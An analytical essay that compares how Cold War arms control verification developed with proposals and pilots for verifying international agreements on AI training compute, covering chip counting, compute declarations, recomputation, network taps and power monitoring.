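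Some of the officials who asked for inspection anywhere never expected to get it, and the demand carried little risk as long as the Soviets could be relied on to refuse. A member of the American delegation wrote in The Foreign Service Journal (2012) that parts of the Reagan administration did not want any agreement that could be obtained and argued for "anywhere, anytime" inspections because the demand was unrealistic. Time also reported that some hard-liners saw the proposal as a way to make the Soviets say no.

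It is less clear whether the Soviet offers were sincere. Glitman did not believe that Moscow was prepared to carry some of them out, and thought it was trying to score propaganda points. The National Security Archive takes them more seriously, and its records show Soviet officials still making such offers in private. On the day the two leaders signed the treaty, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, suggested that inspectors could count the bombs on each side's long-range bombers. Paul Nitze, a veteran American negotiator, replied, "We cannot agree to that." Because the Americans turned down the most far-reaching offers, nobody found out how much access the Soviets would have allowed.

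Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security, described earlier, fits this episode well. The United States discovered in 1987 that it could tolerate less access than it had been asking Moscow to accept.

### Trust, earned or personal

The agreements of the 1970s had produced little visible trust by the mid-1980s. In a 1986 Gallup poll that Dewey cites, 81% of Americans believed the Soviet Union had not lived up to SALT II. In another survey, 65% did not trust it to keep its word. Years of satellite monitoring and confidential meetings had mostly given the two governments more to quarrel about, from the size of missile silos to coded test data.

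Some of this distrust would have persisted whatever the evidence. *Trust or verification?* (Wheeler, Baker and Considine, 2016) describes officials in the first Reagan administration who saw even Soviet compliance as a cover for cheating. It quotes Allan Krass, who observed in 1985 that on such assumptions it was "impossible to imagine verification leading to a growth of trust".

A defender of gradual trust could reply that it was the Soviets who had to change, and that they had been softening for years. *On-Site Inspection for Arms Control* (Shearer, 1984), a study by an American air force colonel, traced this softening from the early 1960s, when Soviet negotiators rejected all verification, to the data exchange of 1979. Shearer proposed continuing in the same way. The United States would start with unilateral gestures, such as admitting Soviet inspectors without asking for the same in return.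 The two sides would then make agreements that did not intrude directly, and finally accept reciprocal inspections.

Shearer wanted inspections to succeed and wrote this step-by-step plan three years before the INF Treaty, but thought it unreasonable to expect them quickly and advised giving the Soviet Union time to change. The Soviet position was softening, but a reader who extended the trend from 1984 would not have predicted that Americans would be living beside a Soviet missile factory by the summer of 1988.

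Wheeler and colleagues argue that a different kind of trust, between leaders, was necessary for the INF Treaty, though not sufficient. They define it as a willingness to become vulnerable in the belief that the other party won't take advantage. In their account, Gorbachev came to trust Reagan in this way at their summits in Geneva in 1985 and Reykjavik in 1986, and would not otherwise have accepted the treaty's inspections.

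Their best evidence is how much Gorbachev risked at home. The General Staff, the defence ministry and the KGB all opposed letting inspectors watch army exercises under the 1986 Stockholm agreement. In meetings of the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, Akhromeyev repeatedly accused the Soviet negotiator, Oleg Grinevsky, of treason. Gorbachev went ahead, and in 1987 he made a series of larger concessions on missiles without getting equal ones back.

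The Reagan administration responded to Gorbachev with restraint. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, later described three rules it followed: it would not try to undermine the Soviet system, it would keep negotiating on arms despite quarrels over other matters, and it would not gloat in public when Moscow gave way. Wheeler and colleagues think this was enough to persuade Gorbachev that further concessions were safe.

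Personal trust of this kind began after the bad years before 1985, so it is consistent with them. But it did not grow out of experience with verification, because no inspector had yet visited a site. Records from the time also show less warmth than the memoirs. Gorbachev later called his April 1987 meeting with Shultz a "milestone", but that week he told the Politburo that the conversation had been "good but empty", and he had complained to Shultz of "extortion".

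Calculation could explain some of the same decisions. In February 1987 Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev urged him to stop tying a deal on intermediate-range missiles to other disputes. Yakovlev argued mainly from timing, according to the National Security Archive's summary of his memorandum. Reagan had less than two years left in office, and the Iran-Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran, had weakened him. The Soviet Union was also about to resume nuclear tests, which would look bad in Europe unless some good news came with them. Gorbachev could have found this persuasive whether or not he trusted Reagan.

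In *Remarks on Signing the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987), Reagan repeated his favourite proverb, "trust, but verify", which leaves open whether trust or verification comes first. Wheeler and colleagues contrast two readings. In one, verification substitutes for trust, so a demand for more inspectors is a sign of less trust. The Obama administration defended its 2015 nuclear deal with Iran this way. In the other, which Wheeler and colleagues prefer, leaders must already have some trust before they will let inspectors in. They concede that Reagan and Gorbachev would still have needed inspections to win over the suspicious people in their own governments.

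The American retreat shows that distrust made American officials want to inspect Soviet sites but also unwilling to let Soviet inspectors into American ones.

### A new leader in Moscow

Gorbachev's change of policy fits the dates better than any other explanation. Brookings (2016), a history of the negotiations, treats the INF Treaty as possible in 1985–87 but not in 1981–83. The main US proposal was much the same in both periods, but the Soviet answer changed. Reagan said at the signing that he had first proposed in November 1981 to eliminate the missiles.

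It also fits the American retreat from its own inspection demands. The United States had asked for inspectors for forty years, and the Soviet Union had refused. When the Soviet Union stopped refusing, American officials had to decide which of their demands they could accept on their own side.

The usual objection is that the Soviet economy could not sustain the arms race, so any leader in Gorbachev's place would have had to give way. Wheeler and colleagues accept that economic weakness helped him win support at home, but they argue that his closest rivals for the leadership in 1985, Viktor Grishin and Grigory Romanov, would probably have been more confrontational. Nobody can test that, though the economy was already in trouble when Gorbachev's predecessors walked out of the talks in 1983. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, call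 the treaty a "big leap" for the Soviets, who accepted very unequal terms and still thought the deal was in their interest.

Gorbachev's new thinking does not seem to have come from good experience with earlier treaties either. His advisers drew on common security, the idea that neither side can be safe while the other feels threatened. The Chernobyl accident in April 1986 then strengthened his belief that the two countries had to break their habits of secrecy and suspicion.

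A change of leader can explain why the Soviet Union agreed, but not why the treaty required site diagrams, warhead detectors and monitors at a factory gate.

### What satellites could not count

Need had more influence on what the treaties contained. The agreements of the 1970s counted silos and submarines instead of missiles and warheads, but Shearer pointed out in 1984 that newer weapons had nothing similarly visible to count in their place.

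Shearer also argued that the early agreements had made this worse. A treaty that limits launchers but not warheads gives each side an incentive to put as many warheads as it can on each missile. The United States began doing this in June 1970, two years before the first agreement, but the treaties encouraged it, and a larger share of each country's striking power ended up in a form that satellites could not count. A mild measure can therefore make a stricter one more necessary without making it any easier to agree on.

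Governments did not accept inspectors just because they were needed. From 1958, a ban on underground nuclear tests would have required inspectors, so governments left underground tests out of the test ban treaty. The need grew between 1979 and 1985 as the Soviet Union deployed more mobile SS-20s, but there were still no inspectors.

Need better explains the 1987 INF Treaty. The United States asked for less verification when the ban became total, then asked for factory monitors again when the similarity of two Soviet missiles gave it a specific reason to want them. Even so, the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* acknowledges that the treaty's inspections could not guarantee that no missile was hidden somewhere in the Soviet Union. Only a right to inspect any site, with no right of refusal, could have offered more assurance, and Washington had decided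 against that because it did not want to give the Soviets the same access to its own sites.

### Proof for the Senate

In 1977 Congress declared that adequate verification should be "an indispensable part" of any arms control agreement. Two years later, senators' doubts that SALT II could be verified helped prevent its ratification. Reagan also attacked the treaty on those grounds before he became president, and his administration then set a stricter standard that gave more weight to on-site inspection.

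Poor relations strengthen only one of the four explanations, American politics. The less Americans trusted the Soviet Union, the more proof they wanted, so years of hostility could lead directly to a stricter treaty if Moscow would sign it. The weak point of this explanation is that it depends on Moscow's consent. The Senate was also hard to satisfy in 1979, and the result was only a treaty without inspectors that never took effect.

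Domestic politics also limited what the United States could accept, as the FBI and the CIA showed in 1987. After the administration scaled back its verification demands, conservatives complained to Time that the new plan would not stop the Soviets from cheating, and Senator Orrin Hatch predicted a "hue and cry for stronger verification measures". The Senate still approved the treaty by a huge majority the following May, so many senators were evidently prepared to vote for weaker verification than the administration had once demanded.

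Gorbachev's change of policy therefore best explains the timing, while need and American politics explain much of what the inspectors were there to do. Trust built up by earlier agreements explains the least about 1987. It is a more plausible explanation for what happened afterwards, when the two sides measured each other's nuclear explosions before committing to a treaty, but by then both governments already wanted to go further.

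### How small steps are supposed to work

Gradual trust-building could still be good advice, even if it did not produce the INF Treaty. The American psychologist Charles Osgood made the classic proposal in 1962. Under his plan, one side announces a small concession, carries it out without waiting for a bargain, and invites the other to respond. If the response is good, the next concession is larger. Each concession is small enough that the side making it can still defend itself if the other takes advantage.

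Gorbachev's behaviour between 1985 and 1987 looks a little like this. He stopped nuclear testing, accepted inspectors at army exercises and then gave way on missiles, making larger concessions as he went. But he received little in return at each stage, and his later concessions were not small.

Andrew Kydd, a political scientist, used game theory to work out how large a gesture must be to reassure the other side. It must be large enough that a state with hostile plans would be unwilling to make it, but small enough that an honest but nervous state would still risk it. A government that agrees to a hotline gives up almost nothing and benefits even if it intends to cheat, so its agreement reveals little about its intentions. Giving up a weapon or opening a factory to inspectors is more convincing because it would hurt a cheater more.

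In *Starting small and renegotiation* (1999), the economist Joel Watson models two partners who are each unsure whether the other is trustworthy. Together they decide how much to put at stake over time, and each can betray the other at any point. In one outcome, they start small and raise the stakes as they learn about each other. Only this outcome survives a strict test of whether the partners would want to renegotiate their plan along the way.

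In Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment*, the best plans the partners could follow still start small, but untrustworthy partners reveal themselves quickly. Two trustworthy partners can cooperate successfully however pessimistic they are at first, because they can set the opening stakes low enough that a betrayal would do little harm. This is encouraging for rivals who begin deeply suspicious of each other, and it does not imply that the early stages have to last for years.

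These models, including Watson's, assume that a partner finds out about a betrayal, but a state that cheats on a treaty tries to keep it secret. If the early steps are too weak to detect cheating, a year with no detected violations gives each government very little evidence that the other is complying, so the checks limit how fast trust can grow.

### A worked example

The numbers here are invented and serve only as an illustration. A government thinks there is a 0.3 chance that its rival is honest, and will take the next large step only when that figure reaches 0.75. An honest rival passes every test. A dishonest one passes each test with probability q. After n passes, the government's belief that its rival is honest should be

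0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × qⁿ)

| Test | Chance that a dishonest rival passes (q) | Belief after each pass |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.5 | 0.46, 0.63, 0.77 |
| Demanding | 0.1 | 0.81 |
| Mild, with a rival waiting for a larger prize | 1 | 0.30, however many tests |

Three mild tests or one demanding test raise the government's confidence that its rival is honest above 0.75. If the tests are so mild that a dishonest rival passes 80% of the time, the government needs nine. If dishonest rivals always behave well until there is something worth stealing, good behaviour before then is not evidence of honesty.

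The demanding test is faster, but it can be dangerous. At the start there is a 63% chance (0.7 × 0.9) that the rival is dishonest and will fail it. If the test means disarming first and waiting to see what happens, failure could be a disaster. The rival would fail a mild first test 35% of the time, with much less at risk. But inviting a rival to accept inspectors is an unusual demanding test, because a refusal does the asking side no harm. The drawback comes if the rival accepts and the inspections are mutual, because the asking side must then admit inspectors too.

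Real tests also produce false alarms, so a vague early agreement can leave the parties more suspicious than no agreement would. Suppose an honest rival passes only 90% of the time, because of accidents or badly drafted rules, while a dishonest one passes half the time. Two passes would raise belief that the rival is honest from 0.30 to 0.58, but one failure would then lower it to 0.22, below where it started. This may be roughly what happened after 1972, when ambiguous limits on missile silos led to public charges of cheating.

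People can disagree about the value of q. Two weeks before the INF signing, Robert Gates, the CIA's deputy director, told his superiors that Soviet reforms were a "breathing space" before the country expanded its military power further. Anyone who believed this would expect a patient adversary to make the same concessions, and so had no reason to change their mind about Soviet intentions. The National Security Archive judges that Gates was almost completely wrong about Gorbachev. Other Americans changed their minds quickly. A week after the signing, a Washington Post poll found that 65% had a favourable impression of Gorbachev.

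### Starting small in the laboratory

Andreoni and Samuelson (2006), in *Building rational cooperation*, tested the advice with people playing the prisoners' dilemma for money. In this game, each of two players earns more by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Each pair played two rounds. The total at stake was always the same, but the experimenters varied how much of it they saved for the second round.

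The researchers had expected a larger second round to have two opposing effects. It gives players more reason to cooperate in the first round, to earn the other's goodwill. But it also gives an untrustworthy player more reason to cooperate at first and betray later, so early cooperation is less reliable evidence of good faith. Players earned the most when the second round was worth one and a half to two times as much as the first.

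With ten dollars at stake, that means risking between $3.33 and $4 in the first round. This is only a modestly small start, at least a third of the total, so it lends little support to opening with a hotline and leaving more serious measures for a decade later. The best opening might be smaller with many rounds instead of two, and results from pairs of people playing for small sums may not carry over to arms control.

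In Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016), *Starting Small*, the players could choose how to divide the stakes across rounds. They came to choose the best-paying division, and gained more from it than players did when the experimenters imposed it. Perhaps offering to start small is itself a sign of good faith. If so, a schedule that two governments design together may work better than one copied from somebody else's treaty.

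### Danger, politics and the Uppsala score

A broader comparison of treaties also suggests that politics mattered more than gradual progress. Wan and colleagues, whose scoring of 31 agreements came up earlier, built their verification score from six variables:

- how many mechanisms an agreement has for checking compliance
- how deep inspectors' access goes
- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties
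- whether inspections happen automatically or a party can delay or refuse them
- what the agreement provides about national technical means
- how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover

They gave the most weight to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access, at 2.0 each. Automatic inspections and coverage of the weapon's life counted for 1.5 each, and the other two factors counted for less.

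The scores follow the danger of the weapons only loosely, which suggests that governments don't simply demand stricter checks on more dangerous weapons. On a 100-point scale, agreements on high-risk weapons scored an average of 14 points higher than those on low-risk ones. Exceptions include the Biological Weapons Convention, which scored low, and the 1992 Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory and scored 36, above the high-risk average. Wan and colleagues conclude that the politics surrounding a negotiation explain such cases better than the danger of the weapons does.

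The symmetry between rivals that they credit for the strictest treaties explains the three highest scores: START I (59), New START (57) and the INF Treaty (54). It does not explain the fourth highest, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which scored 49 although Iran had no right to inspect anybody. Severe pressure on one side can evidently produce strict verification too. The scores measure a treaty's provisions, not how well they worked.

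The scores fit a sudden change better than a gradual one. The INF Treaty, the first to send inspectors to missile bases, already had a score 92% as high as START I's. New START, which came after two more decades of experience, scored slightly lower than its predecessor.

### Data, procedures and people

Early agreements can be useful without creating any trust. Even if SALT did not make the Soviet Union willing to admit inspectors, later negotiators used what it left behind once the Soviets were willing.

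Some of this was standard wording, which negotiators could copy instead of arguing over new language. Glitman recalls that the INF Treaty's promise not to get round the treaty by indirect means came largely from SALT, and that Congress was used to the language. When a visiting American official agreed to add one new word, "undertakings", Glitman had to search a thesaurus, find an archaic Russian equivalent to keep the meaning narrow, and then explain it to senators.

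Negotiators had much more to build on after 1987, when there were working inspections to copy. Mayhew and colleagues describe the system that came out of the 1980s talks as tracking each weapon from when it was first counted until it was destroyed. Negotiators reused that system in later treaties. Some officials also worked on successive treaties. Nikolai Sokov, one of Mayhew's co-authors, worked on the INF Treaty, START I and START II for the Soviet and then the Russian foreign ministry.

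The agreements of the 1970s gave later negotiators less to build on. Under SALT II the two sides had declared only national totals, so the INF negotiators had to compile their lists of bases from scratch. Near the end of the talks, both delegations discovered that their own governments had test rockets and satellite launchers that looked much like the missiles the treaty would ban. The people who ran those programmes had not known that the treaty would affect them. The two sides exchanged diagrams and wrote the rockets into the text. A fuller exchange of data a few years earlier would probably have revealed the problem sooner.

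Two rivals can gain verification know-how without earlier agreements between them. Mayhew and colleagues point out that the IAEA was using inspectors to check declarations before any arms control treaty did, probably because civilian nuclear plants were less sensitive than missile bases. Negotiators can borrow from such a system, or rehearse inspections at home, as the Americans and Soviets did in the spring of 1988.

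Mild measures that work can also discourage preparation for stricter ones. Shearer complained that once satellites had made the first agreements possible, most Americans came to dismiss on-site inspection without considering it, assuming that the Soviets would never accept it. Longer reliance on satellites would make this habit harder to break. The agencies that neglected research on inspection equipment had also concluded that the Soviets would never accept inspection.

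## The same steps translated to AI, 2021–2026

Researchers have proposed AI versions of all five US–Soviet measures, and engineers have begun testing some of them on real chips. However, no government has agreed to let a rival inspect its data centres.

But the tools for AI are maturing in a different order. In 1972 the least intrusive tool, the satellite, was also the one that worked. Satellites can still find a large data centre, but they can't show what its chips are computing. Most tools that could check this without exposing a company's secrets need years of development, whereas inspectors could start counting chips almost immediately.

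### Watching data centres from outside

The clearest sign of a large data centre in a satellite image is its cooling equipment. Researchers often measure computing capacity in H100s, after an Nvidia AI chip released in 2022. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, although the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. Such a building stands out because only 3% of US commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower.

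Smaller sites are harder to identify because their cooling equipment looks ordinary. A thousand chips can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, and a hundred fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a small sample, and an intelligence agency might do better, but nobody in the sample was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a state could hide a site with 10,000 chips or even 100,000.

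Electricity records have the same weakness. Perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, which is a manageable list, but 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts. Cryptocurrency mines and some factories also use power steadily day and night. The records belong to electricity companies, so a rival government would need the host government's cooperation or a spy to get them.

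*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips over searching for buildings. Developers can increasingly spread one training run over several sites, so there may be no single large building to find. Chips are easier to track because very few companies make them. If governments could follow every new chip from the factory to a declared data centre, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

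That first search would be hard. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million but would still leave about a million unaccounted for. Even a small fraction of those would be enough for a serious violation.

### What a declaration can limit

If a government declares how many chips it has and where they are, its rival can calculate the most that those chips could have done. The sum is

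operations = chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × seconds

Take a site with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is roughly the speed of an H100. In practice a training run uses perhaps 40% of that capacity, so the site performs 4 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a second. To reach 10²⁶ operations, a size that several governments have used as a threshold for extra scrutiny, it would need

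10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

An inspector who came once a month could therefore count 100,000 chips on two visits in a row, find nothing wrong, and miss an entire training run between them.

The time depends heavily on where an agreement sets the limit. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would ban training runs above a fixed size. Their limits range from 10²⁴ operations, in a 2025 proposal to halt work on superintelligence, to 10²⁷.

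| Size of training run | 100,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ operations | 289 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10²⁶ | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years |
| 10²⁵ | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 10²⁴ | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

A hidden site too small to spot from orbit would need years to exceed a limit of 10²⁶, but only a month to exceed a limit of 10²⁴.

Recent evidence favours the lower limits. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Claude's maker, Anthropic, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some of the most capable models anywhere. A colleague, Sam McCandlish, added that the company had been recommending a regulatory threshold of 10²⁵ since June, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*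 (2026).

Readers disagreed about how much this damages plans based on counting chips. In the forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called it really bad news for most of them. Vladimir Nesov replied that the strongest models may have used more computing, since the claim covers only "most" models, and that what matters is how much computing the most dangerous abilities require. Nobody outside the companies knows that figure. But a treaty that covered only runs above 10²⁶ would have missed most of one leading company's models for the year.

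The 40% in the calculation is also an assumption, and a suspicious government would not rely on it. At full speed, the site would need less than 12 days. Chips also run faster with less precise numbers, typically about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so an agreement would have to specify which kind of operation it counts.

A declaration becomes more useful if it also says what the chips were doing. In a year, the example site could perform about 1.26 × 10²⁷ operations, enough for twelve runs of 10²⁶. To show that it had not hidden even one, its owner would have to account for

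1 − 10²⁶ / (1.26 × 10²⁷) ≈ 0.92

or 92% of the year's computing. To rule out a hidden run of 10²⁵, the figure would be 99.2%.

Companies already have much of the information for such accounts. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each AI company keep a database of everything it runs, recording the chip-hours, chip type, user, model and purpose. The company would publish a summary so outsiders could check whether it had moved computing away from research on making models more capable. In the paper's illustration, that research takes 66% of a company's computing without a slowdown and 20% with one.

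Dean and Larsen concede that their basic version would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They think extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. At the example site, 6% of a year's computing is about 7.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is enough for seven runs of 10²⁵ operations but not quite enough for one of 10²⁶.

Anthropic has volunteered some declared data of this kind. In September 2026 it published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes figures on how it divides its computing, and said it would give independent evaluators access to monitor its internal systems. A foreign government would want more, since a company can stop volunteering whenever it likes.

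### Notice of a training run

An AI notification would give the size, site and start date of a developer's planned training run. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes this as the first phase of national regulation. Companies would notify their own government before a large run, and later have to show that it was acceptably safe or even wait for permission. The United States had such a reporting rule for runs above 10²⁶ operations from 2023 until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

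Governments could exchange these notices with little effort. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), and it could presumably carry other messages too. But a rival can't easily check whether the notices are true. Radar can detect a missile launch whether or not anybody announced it, while a data centre that has begun to train a model looks much the same from outside as one that is answering customers' questions.

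Governments would also have to agree on what counts as a training run. Developers first train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and then improve it through reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) describes three versions of Claude that had almost identical pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Governments would miss improvements like these if they required notice only of pretraining, but they would receive many notices, most of them trivial, if they required it for every later adjustment.

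### Counting chips and repeating computations

The simplest AI inspection would resemble the baseline inspections of 1988. Inspectors would visit each declared data centre, compare the number of chips with the declaration, and install cameras to show that no chips were removed afterwards. Scher and Thiergart think governments could do this immediately if they granted access. The calculations above depend on this count, although it doesn't show how the owner uses the chips.

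Inspectors could also examine the owner's records of what the chips have done. Verifying these records is hard, and the main method is recomputation. A training run consists of many small steps, each of which turns one saved version of the model into the next. If the owner has kept the saved versions, the data and the code, a checker can repeat a few steps and see whether the results match the records.

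A small sample can go a long way. Suppose the owner divides the record of a run into 100,000 segments and has falsified 1% of them. If the checker repeats 300 segments chosen at random, the chance of hitting at least one false segment is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

or 95%. For a run of 10²⁶ operations, repeating 300 segments takes 3 × 10²³ operations, which a cluster of 1,000 chips could finish in about nine days.

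Recomputation requires the owner to hand over the model, the data and the code, which are among its most valuable secrets. The usual proposal is to rerun the work in a small data centre that both sides have inspected and neither can secretly copy from. Nobody has built one that the United States and China would both trust. An owner could also prepare fake data and code that reproduce correctly but hide what the run was for. Baker and colleagues list tests for such fakes among the unsolved research problems.

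Staffing would get harder as inspections became more sophisticated. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari estimate in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that international nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Inspectors who review training code would probably need to be engineers of that kind, unlike those who count chips. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also expect inspection procedures to need constant revision, since AI changes substantially every 6 to 24 months.

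### How taps and recomputation work together

At Votkinsk, inspectors continuously monitored the plant by measuring what came out of the gate. The nearest equivalent for a data centre is a network tap, a device that records the data passing through a cable.

A tap that copied everything would be a spy's dream, so researchers have designed taps that keep only fingerprints. The device proposed in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) would sit at the edge of a data centre and compute a hash of all the traffic in and out. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a piece of data. Changing the data changes the hash, and nobody can practicably work backwards from the hash to the data. Combined with recomputation, the check would go like this:

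1. Both governments examine the tap before anyone installs it, and agree that it stores only hashes and the times at which the traffic passed.
2. The data centre operates normally. Its owner keeps the original data and declares which jobs it ran.
3. Weeks later, the checking side picks some moments at random.
4. The owner brings the matching data, model and code to the trusted cluster. Substituted data would not fit the recorded hashes.
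5. The cluster repeats the job and compares the result with what passed through the cable.

The checkers could learn almost nothing about the jobs from a list of hashes without recomputation. They also need the tap, which commits the owner to a record before the owner knows which part the checkers will choose. Otherwise, the owner could invent a harmless job after the event and submit that for checking.

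Rounding differences complicate the last step because they can slightly change the result when chips repeat an AI computation. An honest owner could therefore fail a test that required an exact match, but a test that is too tolerant could let a cheater hide something within the allowed difference.

A larger gap is that a tap at the edge of the site does not record work that stays inside. An owner could run the declared jobs on most of the chips and train a secret model on the rest. Taps on the cables between chips would catch more of this work, but the strongest versions would need new hardware beside the chips.

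Power meters offer another way to check for undeclared jobs. Recomputation shows how much work each declared job needs, and the meters show roughly how much work the whole site did. If the declared jobs account for nearly all the electricity used, little is left for a secret run.

The main difficulty is that an owner can pretend to be inefficient. Suppose the example site claims that its jobs use the chips at only 30% of capacity, when good engineers would have managed 40%, and it uses the difference for a secret run. The hidden 10% of capacity amounts to 10¹⁹ operations a second, enough for a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 116 days. The electricity bill would look right because the site did do that much work. To catch this, checkers need a good independent estimate of how efficiently each job could have run, which Baker and colleagues treat as another open problem.

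Researchers are also trying to work out from electrical measurements alone whether a chip is training a model or serving customers. Scher and Thiergart thought this would be difficult if a state tried to disguise the work, but easier if checkers could first study examples with temporary access to the code. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) addresses the disguised case with current measurements from an Nvidia H200 chip, including some taken while training was hidden inside work that was supposed to be serving customers.

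Scher and Thiergart also suggest a cruder method that wouldn't require anyone to interpret signals. Chips training a model together must exchange enormous amounts of data, while chips answering questions in text exchange very little. Inspectors could confirm that a site had divided its chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The groups could still serve customers, but they could not efficiently train a large model together. This method needs only small changes to existing equipment and no access to anyone's code. However, it would be useless at a site that is supposed to train models, and the owner would have to accept a lasting restriction on how the building could be used.

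### The first pilots

The engineering company Amodo is building a pilot that combines taps and recomputation on a rack of H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. The pilot includes DiFR, a method that checks a model's outputs while allowing for rounding differences. The company is also working on power analysis, tap design and ways to prove that a chip's memory has been wiped.

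Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site with racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods there, controls the test plan, and publishes the results, including failures. This matters because a company that sells or promotes verification equipment has an interest in saying that it works, and the description of both pilots comes from Amodo.

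The pilots can show whether a method works at all and how an attacker might beat it, but a tap that keeps up with one rack of tens of chips may not keep up with the example site, which has 100,000. The owners are also willing participants. The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, which Amodo cites as a model, was more demanding because each government had to let its main rival bring equipment to a nuclear test.

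In another experiment, OpenMined, a non-profit, worked with the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic to run code, which the parties had inspected, on private data from more than one organisation without revealing any organisation's data to the others. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks this approach is ready for wider use on commercial models. It relies on confidential computing, a security feature of recent AI chips that keeps data hidden from whoever operates the machine. But the feature's designers had commercial customers in mind, and Harack would not rely on it to withstand a determined effort by the United States or China to break in.

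### Where the proposals start

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, gives the most detailed assessment of which AI agreements can be verified. They judged that governments could already verify some agreements to share knowledge about AI risks or pool resources, but not rules about what data centres compute. They thought those rules would become verifiable with five years of serious effort, but expected verification for AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even then.

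Researchers who broadly agree on the tools still disagree about which should come first.

| Proposal | Starts with | Leaves for later |
|---|---|---|
| Baker | A limited system based on features built into chips, with inspections to check the chips | Wider coverage, using legal powers agreed at the start |
| Belfield | Joint testing of models, then a network of national AI safety institutes | Monitoring in the fourth phase, trial data-centre inspections in the fifth |
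| Scher and Thiergart | Inspectors and cameras in data centres | Less intrusive technology, after years of research |
| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work | Taps, sensors and secure chips, once tested |
| Harack | Confidential computing on existing chips | A neutral data centre secure enough for state secrets |
| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | Continuous monitoring through power, trade and cloud data | Inspections, mainly when something looks wrong |

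Belfield's plan for an international AI agency is the closest to the step-by-step model. The agency would grow out of cooperation among allies, develop safeguards at international summits, and only then begin to monitor compliance and try out inspections. Belfield expects this to take years or decades. The plan's leverage is that countries that refused the safeguards could not import the best chips. That resembles the bargain behind civilian nuclear inspections more than anything between Washington and Moscow, and it would be less persuasive to a rival that could make its own chips. Belfield also assumes that AI progress will continue to depend mainly on computing power, and says the plan would be much less compelling if better algorithms became the main source of progress. Kaplan's figures suggest that this shift is already happening to some extent.

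Baker's plan sounds similar but introduces intrusive measures much less gradually. The first system would be small, but it would probably include inspections from the start because someone has to confirm that the chips' built-in features are genuine. Baker cites as precedent that the superpowers inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. But the START talks were already under way by then, so this is weak evidence that a small system has to prove itself before governments will discuss a larger one. The better argument for Baker's approach is that if an agreement already contains the power to inspect more sites, governments can use it in a crisis without negotiating a new treaty.

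Scher and Thiergart come closest to reversing the usual order. They say most of the methods they studied need years of research, but physical access can often substitute for them. A government that wanted an agreement next year could send people to count chips, watch the doors and switch off machines whose use nobody could explain. The methods that need more research would come later and allow the inspectors to withdraw.

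Whether rivals would accept this depends on the trade-off between transparency and security. Counting chips reveals the location and size of a data centre, which is sensitive but has a precedent. Baker notes that the superpowers told each other where their missile bases were. Letting foreign inspectors read training code would reveal far more. An early agreement could therefore include chip counts and postpone recomputation until a trusted cluster exists. The two sides could also start storing hashes immediately, so that the checking side can later use them to test the owner's account of past training runs. That works only if both sides trusted the taps when they installed them.

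Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification instead of a fixed sequence of steps. Each layer could in principle check compliance without the others. The layers are security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Those that rely on people could be ready first because they need little new technology. How well they work depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal those employees are, so a secret project with 20 carefully chosen people might never produce a whistleblower.

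Using several verification methods reduces the need to perfect any one of them. If three independent methods each had a 50% chance of missing a violation, all three would miss it only one time in eight. The benefit shrinks if the methods can fail for the same reason, such as a government hiding the whole site.

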